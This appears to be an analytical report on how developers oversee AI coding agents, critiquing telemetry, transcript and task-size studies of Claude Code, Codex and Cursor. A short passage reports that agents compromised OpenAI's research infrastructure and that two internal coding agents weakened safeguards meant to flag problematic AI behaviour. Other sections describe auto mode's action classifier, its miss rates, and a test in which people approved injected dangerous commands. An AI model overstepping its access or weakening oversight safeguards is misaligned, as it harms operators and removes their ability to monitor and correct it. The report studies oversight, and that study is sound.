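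Default settings are a more serious problem for the comparison. Because Claude Code still asked for approval by default, a beginner who disliked an action could refuse it at the prompt instead of pressing Escape. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts. If a turn contains three prompts and a user refuses 7% of them, the chance of at least one refusal is about 20%, more than twice the experienced users' interruption rate. The 93% covers all users and three prompts is a guess, so this isn't an estimate of what beginners do. But if the study didn't count refusals as interruptions, beginners may step in more often than experienced users.

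User turnover may also affect both curves, which cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025. The study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, including weekends. These unusually heavy users may have preferred auto-approve from their first week, and people who gave up on the agent don't appear in the later part of the curves. A gradual slope like this can appear when cautious users leave and enthusiastic ones stay, as well as when users build up trust, which is how Anthropic interprets it. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would separate the two explanations.

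Finally, the study plots auto-approval and interruptions separately. More than 40% of experienced users' sessions run on auto-approve, but the interruptions could come mostly from the remaining sessions, where people still approve each action. Anthropic's interpretation holds only if they come from the auto-approved sessions.

So the figures are evidence against the idea that large numbers of experienced users switch on auto-approve and walk away, but they don't establish how much supervision there is. Interruptions are also a small part of how people correct agents. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding-agent sessions from real users, found that people interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns in Claude Code, a stable rate over time. After roughly 46% of prompts, they let the turn finish and then pushed back on the result. A count of interruptions therefore misses corrections from developers who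 prefer to read the finished work before objecting.

### Why the agent stops, and why people stop it

Clarification stops are the other way a turn can end early. In a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex work it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster with complexity than their interruptions did. To find out why, Anthropic had a Claude model read 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns and group similar reasons. The most common were:

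| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had received enough help to go on alone | 7% |
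| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about 37% of interruptions clearly redirect the work, by correcting it or changing its goal. Another 14% come from people who have had enough help or want to take over, for instance to test or commit the code by hand. These interruptions show human involvement, but they don't show that someone caught an error in time. Interruptions of a slow or hanging agent could come from someone who watches every step or from someone who comes back later and finds it stuck. About a third of interruptions fall outside the listed reasons.

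When the agent stops itself, it seems more like it is handing delegated work back to the user. Nearly half of these stops concern a decision or a vague instruction, which suggests that people often leave choices open without meaning to delegate them. Anthropic thinks the model has some ability to recognise its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it edits anything, may affect the count. *SWE-chat* found far fewer agent stops than Anthropic did, and fewer agent stops than user interruptions. Both studies cover Claude Code, so either they define a stop differently or their users and settings differ considerably. It seems unwise to rely on the claim that the agent stops itself more often than people stop it.

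### Human involvement in API calls

Anthropic also sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, nearly half of them in software engineering, and used a Claude model to classify each call based on its surrounding context. The model classified 73% of calls as apparently having a person in the loop and 80% as having at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

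Human involvement was less common on harder tasks. The model detected some form of it in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, although it can't tell how experienced its API customers' users are.

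Anthropic treats these shares as upper bounds because the model sometimes labelled calls as having a human when there was none. When staff checked its work, its labels of no human involvement were nearly always right. A program may, for example, ask Claude to moderate a comment that a person wrote on a website, so the transcript contains a human's words although nobody is steering the agent. If one in ten of the calls labelled as having a human were wrong, the 73% would really be about 66%. The error may also be larger for simple tasks, which would tend to include moderation and similar jobs. In that case, the real gap would be smaller than the one between 87% and 67%.

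The upper bound covers only human involvement visible in the call's context, so it excludes any later review. The 73% is a share of sampled actions, which gives long coding jobs more weight, and not the share of agents, tasks or developers with a person in the loop.

### What an approval is worth

The 93% acceptance rate for permission prompts doesn't show how carefully people answer them. Most prompts concern routine commands that a careful reader would also accept, so both attentive users and people who click without reading would have high acceptance rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives a rate of 97%. That would mean the refusal rate had more than halved since March, but Anthropic doesn't explain the change, and a different mix of users or commands could have caused it.

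A better comparison comes from the August post, which reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Anthropic takes this to mean that people scrutinise plans more closely than individual commands, which is probably true. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to revise it. The user selects "No, keep planning" and then tells the agent what to change, so many of these rejections may be revisions to plans the user broadly liked. Even so, the comparison suggests that some developers have moved their attention from single actions to the overall approach, which a count of approved commands would not show.

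To test whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most developers, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start. Still, so few testers refused that it is hard to treat approvals in telemetry as proof that somebody reviewed the action.

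Many developers had stopped answering prompts anyway. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips nearly all checks. Almost half of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules, such as permission to run anything in Python, are broad enough to allow practically any action. The 25% is not directly comparable with February's range of 20% to over 40%, which covers sessions that ran with full auto-approve rather than sessions that started in bypass mode.

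### Auto mode and the change of default

In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, the agent can read files and make edits inside the project without review. For most other actions, such as shell commands, a classifier uses the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to decide whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't lead it to a bad decision. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, the product involves the user again.

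In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. By August, Anthropic was comparing the classifier with typical users, and the classifier did far better in that comparison, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands that the paid testers had seen.

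Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because developers choose the mode. If they switch to manual approval for their riskiest work, manual sessions will contain more harm even when people review them well. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes one customer who does this, Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto. He leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each tool call by hand.

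On August 14, Anthropic began making auto mode the default, starting with new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, so later data on auto-approval won't be comparable with February's series.

Vorwerck, writing for Anthropic, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. "Interruptions" here seems to include permission prompts, since Vorwerck attributes the increase to sessions pausing less often. The February study counted only cases in which a person stopped the agent. Removing most prompts automatically lengthens the time between pauses, so the nine-fold increase doesn't mean that turns became nine times longer or that people stepped in one ninth as often.

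The customers' accounts are more informative, although Anthropic picked them to promote the feature. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when necessary. One agent that Zhou started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at Garner Health, says that employees no longer "have to monitor their agents for hours on end". Neither account sounds like the active monitoring that Anthropic inferred in February.

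These people still supervise their agents, mostly before and after the run. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how developers make permission decisions, cites earlier interviews that identified four forms of oversight: control set up in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring in real time, and review afterwards. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands in their settings before the agent starts, and they get its overnight work as pull requests to review in the morning. Zhou also turns auto mode off when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request, and reads each review before it goes out. In Claude Code's telemetry, the overnight run would appear as seven hours of work with no approvals and no interruptions, whether Zhou then spent an hour on the three pull requests or merged them after a quick look.

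## Session transcripts and task records: who decides, and how large the delegated tasks are

A session transcript often shows whether the developer or the agent chose the approach, which telemetry doesn't show. In June 2026, Anthropic published a study in which a Claude model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that around 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. The same month, OpenAI published a study of Codex in which a model estimated how long delegated tasks would have taken a person.

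### Who decides what in a session

Anthropic's model lists the meaningful decisions in a session and sorts them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It then attributes each decision to the user or to Claude. Each session therefore gets two scores, one for how much of the planning the user did and one for how much of the execution.

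On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. That works as a rule of thumb, but it understates Claude's role in planning. Claude made the other 30% of the planning decisions, choosing part of the goal, the approach or when to stop.

For the invented coupon repair, the model's list might look like this:

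| Decision | Kind | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix the double discount | Planning | Developer |
| Rewrite the coupon module | Planning | Agent |
| Leave that module alone and fix the cart | Planning | Developer |
| Add a test | Planning | Developer |
| Open a pull request | Planning | Developer |
| Which files to search and read | Execution | Agent |
| How to change the cart code | Execution | Agent |
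| What the new test checks | Execution | Agent |
| How to repair the code after the failed test | Execution | Agent |

The developer made four of the five planning decisions (80%) and none of the four execution decisions (0%). But the instruction to fix the cart also determines which files to change, which is an execution decision under Anthropic's definitions. If the model classifies the instruction that way, the developer's shares become 75% of planning and 20% of execution. Either reading is defensible. The count also gives every decision the same weight, although keeping the agent out of a module that two other teams depend on mattered far more than asking for a test.

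It is hard to know how often the model credits decisions correctly. When Anthropic compared some of its labels with telemetry, over 90% of sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. That supports the labels for the kind of work, which are easier to assign than credit for a decision. Anthropic also reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger model on most sessions, but two models can make the same mistake, such as crediting the user with a plan that Claude proposed and the user only accepted. Anthropic warns that human labels may not be a reliable standard either, because sessions may be too long and complex.

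The 70% and 20% figures are averages over seven months, so they don't show whether people kept as many decisions for themselves in April as in October. The sample also averages only 1.7 sessions per person, too few to track individuals over time.

The study covers only interactive sessions. Anthropic left out runs started by a single command, programs built on its development kit, and Claude Code inside other companies' code editors. It describes the non-interactive part as "a substantial share of activity" but gives no figure. Including scripted runs would probably lower the user's share. Including sessions in code editors might raise it, because developers who have the changed lines in front of them may direct the agent more closely. The split for all Claude Code use could therefore be quite different.

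### How much work one prompt sets off

Anthropic also counted actions, which needs less judgement. A typical session had about four turns. The average prompt set off around ten actions, and Claude wrote about 2,400 words per turn. In about 2% of sessions, the average prompt set off more than 100 actions, and in one in 2,300 it set off more than 500.

The number of actions Claude took per turn varied with who made the decisions. Claude took about eight actions when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions itself. Some difference in this direction is expected, since a person who dictates each edit has to write more often. But even the users who made nearly all the execution decisions delegated several actions per message.

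Expertise made a similar difference. A prompt typically set off about five actions and 600 words of output in novice sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. Anthropic rated expertise in the task at hand, regardless of job title, so a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counts as a novice, while an accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert.

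Part of the gap between novices and experts comes from what experts work on. Anthropic found that each step up its five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions per prompt, after adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the Claude model family. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions per prompt (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with 140% more in the unadjusted figures.

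The rating also depends partly on supervision. The model takes into account how precisely users frame their directions, what they ask Claude to verify, and whether they correct Claude or Claude corrects them. A person who checks and corrects the agent is therefore more likely to be rated an expert, so it is risky to say that expertise causes longer runs of work. The overlap is still useful for judging human involvement, because among these groups, the sessions with the most agent work per prompt were also the ones in which people visibly checked more.

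### How OpenAI estimates the size of a task

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares three groups of Codex users: individuals on personal plans, members of organisations on business plans, and OpenAI staff. All six authors are OpenAI employees or paid contractors, or list the company as an affiliation.

Johnston and colleagues estimated task size only for individuals, using a random 0.1% of the personal accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. A small model, GPT-5 mini, read a subset of the requests from these accounts and estimated how many minutes of active work an experienced person would need to complete each one without AI. The researchers instructed it to exclude waiting, approvals, builds and the agent's own running time.

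| Share of active individual users who sent at least one request of this size | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour or more | 35.4% | 70.2% |
| Eight hours or more | 2.1% | 25.6% |

The eight-hour share grew about twelvefold. The paper's summary puts the rise at "nearly tenfold" because it counts from the start of the year.

A user needs only one large request in a month to count, so people who send more requests are more likely to qualify even if their requests are no larger. Suppose every user sends *n* requests a month and each request has the same chance *p* of being large. The share of users with at least one large request is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* stays fixed, users would have to send 2.8 times as many requests to raise the one-hour share from 35.4% to 70.2%, which is plausible for such a fast-growing product. The same increase would raise the eight-hour share only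 from 2.1% to about 5.7%, and reaching 25.6% would take nearly 14 times as many requests. Heavier use could therefore explain most of the rise in the one-hour share, but the eight-hour rise almost certainly has another cause too.

The increase may come from the same people making bigger requests, or from a change in who uses Codex. Johnston and colleagues report that weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold between January and June, with the fastest growth among people who aren't developers. Someone who can't program may ask for a complete application in one message, where a developer would split the job into a dozen requests and look at each result. The single request would count as a day's work, while each of the developer's requests might count as less than an hour, even though both people wanted the same application.

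Errors in the estimates could also inflate the eight-hour share. Johnston and colleagues checked the model by having it estimate times for 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores, which is enough to tell easy problems from hard ones. But contest problems are short and fully specified, so the check is weak evidence of how well the model estimates vague requests that might take a person six hours or twelve. Even rare errors matter, because a single wrong estimate can add a user to the eight-hour share. If the model wrongly put one request in a thousand over the eight-hour line, a person who sent 100 small requests would have roughly a 10% chance of being counted among the users with a day-long task.

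### Why a large request isn't a completed one

The model estimates how long the requested work would take a person, whether or not Codex completes it. "Build me an online shop" counts as several days of work even if Codex delivers nothing. The eight-hour figure therefore measures the size of the tasks people request. OpenAI has since estimated how often agents complete its own staff's tasks unaided, but Johnston and colleagues have no such measure for the individuals in their sample.

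Anthropic's study did judge outcomes, but its results depend heavily on the standard of proof. Among users with at least intermediate expertise, 91% to 92% of sessions were at least partly successful, but only 28% to 33% met the strictest standard, which required hard evidence such as passing tests or a commit that matched the work. Many of the other sessions may have succeeded without leaving proof in the transcript. Still, this wide gap is a good reason not to count requests as finished work.

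Johnston and colleagues found that users were more than twice as likely to request over an hour's work in the first turn of a thread as in the fourth. They infer that people ask for the broad task first and refine it afterwards. A request for a day's work may therefore be followed by a lot of steering.

In the week before June 11, 2026, only 60.3% of Codex turns used any external tool, according to the paper OpenAI announced in *How agents are transforming work* (2026). In the other 40%, Codex replied without searching a file, running a command or editing anything, much as a chatbot would. The paper's picture is more mixed than that of the announcement, which describes a shift from single interactions to "delegated, long-horizon tasks".

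### Running several agents at once

Codex keeps each job in its own thread, so a user can start another agent while the first is working. Johnston and colleagues counted agents as simultaneous when their turns in different threads overlapped by more than 30 seconds, and recorded each user's highest count during the week before June 11.

More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point in a week. Outside OpenAI, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of organisational users had no overlapping turns, and most of the rest peaked at two agents at once. Among OpenAI staff, only 10.7% never ran more than one agent at a time, while 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point.

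A weekly peak makes parallel work look more common than it is. A developer who uses one agent at a time all week, except on Tuesday, when they start a second a minute before the first finishes, counts as running two. The figure also doesn't show how long people keep three agents running or how they divide their attention among them.

Johnston and colleagues measured each person's daily agent running time by adding up all their turns, leaving out scripted runs and any gap longer than 30 minutes. The median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent work on June 11. At the 99th percentile, staff averaged about 71 hours a day, up nearly 88% since April 7. That is equivalent to about three agents running day and night, or seven throughout a ten-hour working day. Nobody can follow that much work as it happens, so any careful supervision must consist of instructions beforehand, occasional checks and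 review of the results. Some of the 71 hours may be waiting time, because gaps of up to 30 minutes, such as a slow test run, still count.

Outside OpenAI, running time at the 99th percentile also grew, by about 25% among organisational users and 50% among individuals. The median user in each group still used Codex only intermittently.

Johnston and colleagues treat the figures for OpenAI staff as a preview of what work may look like once the obstacles to adoption are gone. They acknowledge that OpenAI is an unusually favourable place for agents, because its staff have no usage limits, know the models well and had training sessions in the spring. By June, Codex produced 99.8% of the text that staff generated with Codex and ChatGPT combined, compared with 63.3% for organisational users and 16.5% for individuals. A company that pays for every run and keeps agents away from customer data may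 never show the same pattern.

The paper's claims about human work go beyond its data. Johnston and colleagues describe the staff who use agents most intensively as people who delegate, monitor, review and coordinate, but they measured only the delegating. They also write that most external users do most of their work themselves. That doesn't follow from running one agent at a time, because a developer with a single agent may write no code.

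### How developers correct agents in public sessions

Outsiders can read the transcripts in *SWE-chat*, but not those of either company. Baumann and colleagues at Stanford collect the sessions from public GitHub projects whose developers have installed a tool from the company Entire. The tool saves each session, links it to the resulting commit and marks whether the agent or the person wrote each line. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, with over 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls.

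That is about nine tool calls per prompt, close to the ten actions that Anthropic reports. The agreement is reassuring, although about 69% of the sessions come from Claude Code, the same product that Anthropic's figure describes.

*SWE-chat* sorts sessions by who wrote the committed code. In 41.1% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of it, which the paper calls vibe coding. In 25%, the person wrote all of it and used the agent for other things, such as explaining code or finding a bug. In the remaining 33.9%, both wrote some of the code. The vibe-coding share rose over eight months, from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

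Developers in Claude Code sessions pushed back at about the same rate, roughly 46%, however they divided the coding with the agent. Pushback includes corrections, outright rejections and reports that something still doesn't work. Together with interruptions, it affected 50.2% of prompts. Developers handed over nearly all of the typing, but they kept objecting to the results even when the agent wrote everything, which suggests they were still checking its work.

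Pushback doesn't necessarily mean that a developer read the code, however. A person can write "The button still doesn't work", which counts as pushback, after only clicking the button. A model assigned the pushback labels, and *SWE-chat* advises readers not to take them at face value.

The figures on how much agent-written code was kept are firmer evidence because they come from comparing files. Of the lines agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit. The rate was 65% in vibe-coding sessions and 55.9% in mixed ones. People deleted most of the rest before committing. *SWE-chat* points out that the higher rate in vibe-coding sessions may mean that the agent did better or that the person looked less closely.

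Security scans seem to favour the second explanation, but they are shaky evidence about how carefully anyone read the code. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security problems per thousand added lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.12 in commits that people wrote alone. The rate for all commits together was only 0.13. If that total covers the same commits, the vibe-coded ones can account for only a few per cent of the added lines, despite making up 41% of sessions. Some of the human-only commits must then be very large, and they may contain imported or generated files, which would lower the human-only rate.

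People also interrupt Claude Code disproportionately often when it presents a finished plan and asks to begin. This step makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but was the last call before 14.7% of interruptions. That is consistent with the high rejection rate for plans that Anthropic reports, although the two figures may partly count the same behaviour if the logs record a rejected plan as an interruption.

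The sample is small and unusual. Entire's own project supplies about 16% of the sessions, and people who install a tool to keep track of their prompts may supervise more closely than most. Sessions that end without a commit are usually missing from the data, so *SWE-chat* probably overstates how much agent code survives and may miss some of the angriest corrections. The survival rate also depends on who is in the sample. It rose from 44.3% in the April version to 59.4% in the September version, while the number of projects more than tripled and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Better agents may have contributed to the rise, but the comparison can't establish that.

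### Acceptance and planning among Cursor users

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, has used data from Cursor to study much larger groups of developers. The first study covers the period after Cursor released its agent in November 2024. According to a newsletter summary, Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, the sample included 86,665 developers in 1,000 organisations, and the analysis of what people asked used 77,024 messages.

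In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Schulz reports that about 61% of opening requests told the agent to implement something. The others mostly asked for explanations or plans. More experienced developers were slightly more likely to ask for a plan before any code, by 1.6 percentage points for an extra 6.6 years of work. Developers who planned first also accepted more of the agent's code.

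Cursor records whether users accept the agent's edits. The acceptance rate rose by about 6% relative to the average for every 6.6 years of a developer's experience, so if the average were 50%, it would rise to 53%. For line completions, junior developers had the higher acceptance rate. Schulz, Cursor's president, suggests that experienced developers may give better instructions, feel more confident about judging code, or choose tasks that suit an agent.

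A higher acceptance rate can also mean lower standards. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports that designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did. Greater confidence in reading code is unlikely to explain the difference, since designers are hardly better than engineers at judging it. They may ask for simpler things or look only at the result on the screen. The acceptance rate therefore doesn't show whether a developer checked the code.

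Sarkar argues that agents may replace typing code with "the semantic activity of instructing and evaluating agents", as quoted in LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). The data are stronger evidence of instructing than of evaluating. Organisations merged 39% more pull requests after the agent became Cursor's default, with no significant change in how often they reverted them, so there is at least no sign that checking fell sharply. The comparison covers only 24 organisations with Cursor and eight without.

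Melas-Kyriazi's *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, another Cursor summary, describes the later study, which follows developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Weekly messages per user grew by 44%. Low-complexity messages grew by 22% and high-complexity messages by 68%, mostly in the last six weeks. Developers initially used better models for more of the same work and took four to six weeks to move on to harder tasks. That delay somewhat supports Anthropic's view that habits lag behind what models can do.

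Melas-Kyriazi also writes that the developer's job is shifting to managing what the AI produces, and cites a 51% increase in messages about code review. But messages of all kinds grew by 44%. If both figures use the same basis, the share about review rose by about 5% (1.51 ÷ 1.44 ≈ 1.05), which is compatible with a small shift towards review. A developer who asks an agent to review code may be using it to help supervise, or may be delegating the supervision too.

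In Sarkar's first study, the average size of merged pull requests didn't change significantly. Cursor has since reported on its Insights page that AI edits per developer nearly tripled from the first week of January and that the median pull request more than doubled in size. The increase in pull request size suggests that developers are delegating larger tasks, although a developer can also build up a large pull request from many small instructions.

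### Where decisions, actions and task hours disagree

Suppose one developer writes a page of exact instructions for moving 300 files to a new library, and another types "make the site faster". The migration may take 400 agent actions, but the developer has already made nearly all the important choices. Speeding up the site may take 30, but the agent chooses what to speed up, what to sacrifice and when to stop. The migration involves more delegation when measured by actions but less when measured by planning decisions, and a model that estimates task hours might give both tasks a full day.

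| What researchers count | What it reveals | What can change it without any change in delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Who chose the goal, the approach and the details | How finely the model divides decisions, and whom it credits for an accepted plan |
| Actions per prompt | How much the agent does before the person writes again | The number of files involved, or tools that combine several steps |
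| Task hours | How much work people try to hand over in one request | More requests per user, or errors in the estimate |

People make only 20% of execution decisions in Anthropic's data, yet they push back after nearly half of prompts in *SWE-chat*. Both findings can be true. In a session of four turns with ten actions each, a user who objects twice still leaves dozens of small choices to the agent. A user can also supervise the work by reporting that a page still crashes, without deciding how to fix it.

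The measures of task size also grew at very different rates. Anthropic estimated from the price of similar freelance jobs that the value of the average session rose by 27% in seven months. At Cursor, the share of high-complexity messages rose by about a sixth, if the growth figures are comparable. Codex users with an eight-hour request increased twelvefold. These figures cover different products and users, and the Codex figure is based on each person's largest request of the month. A modest shift in the size of ordinary requests can multiply the number that cross a high threshold, so the smaller figures are a better guide to the typical task.

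The findings on experience are harder to reconcile because each source defines it differently. Anthropic's expertise rating depends on how someone handles one task, Sarkar counts years of work, and Anthropic's telemetry study counts sessions with Claude Code. All three associate experience with giving the agent more freedom, measured by actions per prompt in the first, accepted code in the second and auto-approval in the third. None shows that experienced people also delegate more of the planning. Anthropic has the data to test this but reports who makes the decisions separately from expertise.

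Stored instructions will make it harder to tell from transcripts who made a decision. In Codex, a skill is a reusable set of instructions, such as a team's rules for tests or for writing reports. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of weekly users who invoked at least one skill rose from 5.4% on March 1 to 26.6% on June 11, and that 96.2% of OpenAI staff did so. A team that writes down its testing rules makes those decisions once, and its later transcripts show a short prompt followed by a long run of agent work. Unless the classifier attributes stored rules to the people who wrote them, the measured human share of decisions will fall as teams write down more of their decisions.

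## AI companies' records of their own staff

OpenAI and Anthropic also publish figures on their own employees, who use coding agents more heavily than almost anyone else. An employer can see much more than a software vendor can, including what each person was working on, whom they asked for help and how many meetings they attended. People outside these companies have few other sources. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

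Both companies sell the agents they measure and choose what to publish. Their figures are best read as case studies of two workplaces unusually keen on using coding agents.

### How OpenAI samples, sizes and judges tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) follows the company's research organisation from January to August. OpenAI calls nearly everyone there a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The data cover most of their coding-agent use.

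OpenAI uses an AI classifier to determine whether the agent achieved what the researcher asked for. It groups the tasks by how long they would have taken a person and reports a success rate for each group. It counts only tasks whose outcome it can establish and drops any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

The time estimates are rough. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, which uses the same kind of estimate, found "promising accuracy" on a set of software tasks but cautioned that models lack context about a user's expertise and way of working. The same bug might take the code's author an hour and a newcomer a day.

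Leaving out unclear outcomes could matter more. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks have no clear outcome and 30 of the other 60 succeed. The published success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be from 30% to 70%. The missing tasks probably aren't typical. A test can show whether a bug fix worked, but it may take weeks to find out whether an experiment was well designed. The published rates therefore probably describe well-defined engineering work better than open-ended research.

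### The rise in unaided completion

In November, OpenAI published a second report, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, with estimates of how often agents completed tasks with no human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Estimated time for a person | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
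|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate doubled for the shorter tasks and nearly tripled for the longer ones. In October, agents still completed fewer than half of the tasks in either group without help.

Some of the other tasks succeeded with a person's help. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that was also true in March, when 13% of these tasks succeeded unaided, more than 26% succeeded in total. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports.

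OpenAI concludes from the September figure that agents still need significant human steering. That is likely, but an intervention doesn't prove that the agent needed one. People also interrupted Claude Code because it was slow or because they wanted to take over.

This also makes the trend harder to interpret, because unaided completion depends on people's behavior as well as the agent's ability. Suppose an agent would complete 50 of 100 tasks correctly if left alone, but the researcher steps in on 27 of those 50, perhaps to hurry it along or change a detail. Unaided completion is 23%. Later, the researcher is running several agents at once and steps in on only four of the 50. Unaided completion is now 46%, although the agent has not improved.

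Part of the increase could come from researchers watching less. This seems unlikely to explain all of it, since the success rates in the September report, which include tasks where people helped, also generally rose between January and July.

Researchers may also have become better at giving instructions. A researcher who learns to name the right files and describe the expected result will need to intervene less often. In that case, human involvement has moved to the start of the task, and a count of interventions doesn't include it.

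### Which tasks researchers hand over

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the increase may not be due only to a change in the agents' ability. Such a change in assignments could have a large effect, because completion rates in OpenAI's data differ widely by type of task. From August 1 to October 18, agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks unaided when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

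If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task and agents never got better at either, the average would be 25% when all the tasks were serving code and 46% when 39% of them were monitoring (0.39 × 79 + 0.61 × 25 ≈ 46). That change in the mix of tasks would by itself produce nearly all of the increase OpenAI found for two-to-four-hour tasks.

The real change in the mix was surely less extreme, but it may have gone in this direction. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, research and infrastructure code dominated in January. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring runs. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI sorted its agents' text rather than their tasks, and a monitoring agent can produce a lot of text in one long job.

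Changes in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. As agents improve, researchers delegate work they used to do themselves, which is likely to be harder than what they delegated first. Grouping tasks by how long they would take a person only partly solves this, because three hours of renaming variables falls in the same group as three hours of tracking down an intermittent fault.

OpenAI could separate the two effects by recalculating the October rate with March's mix of tasks, or by giving the March and October agents the same tasks. Until it does, the rate rose enough in both groups of tasks that it is reasonable to believe agents improved, but not that they became exactly twice as good.

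A success rate also leaves out side effects, since an agent can do what the researcher asked and still do damage that someone has to catch. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and temporarily shut down the service it used to run training jobs. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI disclosed another incident in October, in which two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

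### Anthropic's engineers in 2025

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) is the company's first detailed study of its own staff. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025.

| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
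| Longest chain of tool calls without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity, on a scale of 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Anthropic summarises the first row by writing that Claude Code now generally handles around 20 actions before it needs human input. That figure is based on the longest run of tool calls between human messages in each transcript. If an agent makes three tool calls after one message, four after the next and 21 after the last, the transcript counts as 21, although the average is about nine. The typical stretch of independent work was probably shorter than 20 actions.

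The mix of tasks also changed. New features grew from 14.3% to 36.9% of usage, and code design and planning from 1.0% to 9.9%. Building a feature usually takes more steps than explaining code, so the chains would have become longer even if engineers had treated each kind of task as before. The drop in human turns is harder to explain by the change in tasks, because people would probably write more often during harder ones. That drop, together with the fall in interventions per session that Anthropic reported for later that year, is fairly good evidence that its engineers directed the agent less while it worked.

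Anthropic goes further and writes that Claude "requires less oversight". The transcripts can't establish that because they don't record what people read or tested afterwards, and the survey suggests that people still checked a great deal. Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, up from 28% a year earlier. Yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. Someone who uses Claude in 59% of their work and fully delegates 20% still supervises about two thirds of the work done with Claude to some extent.

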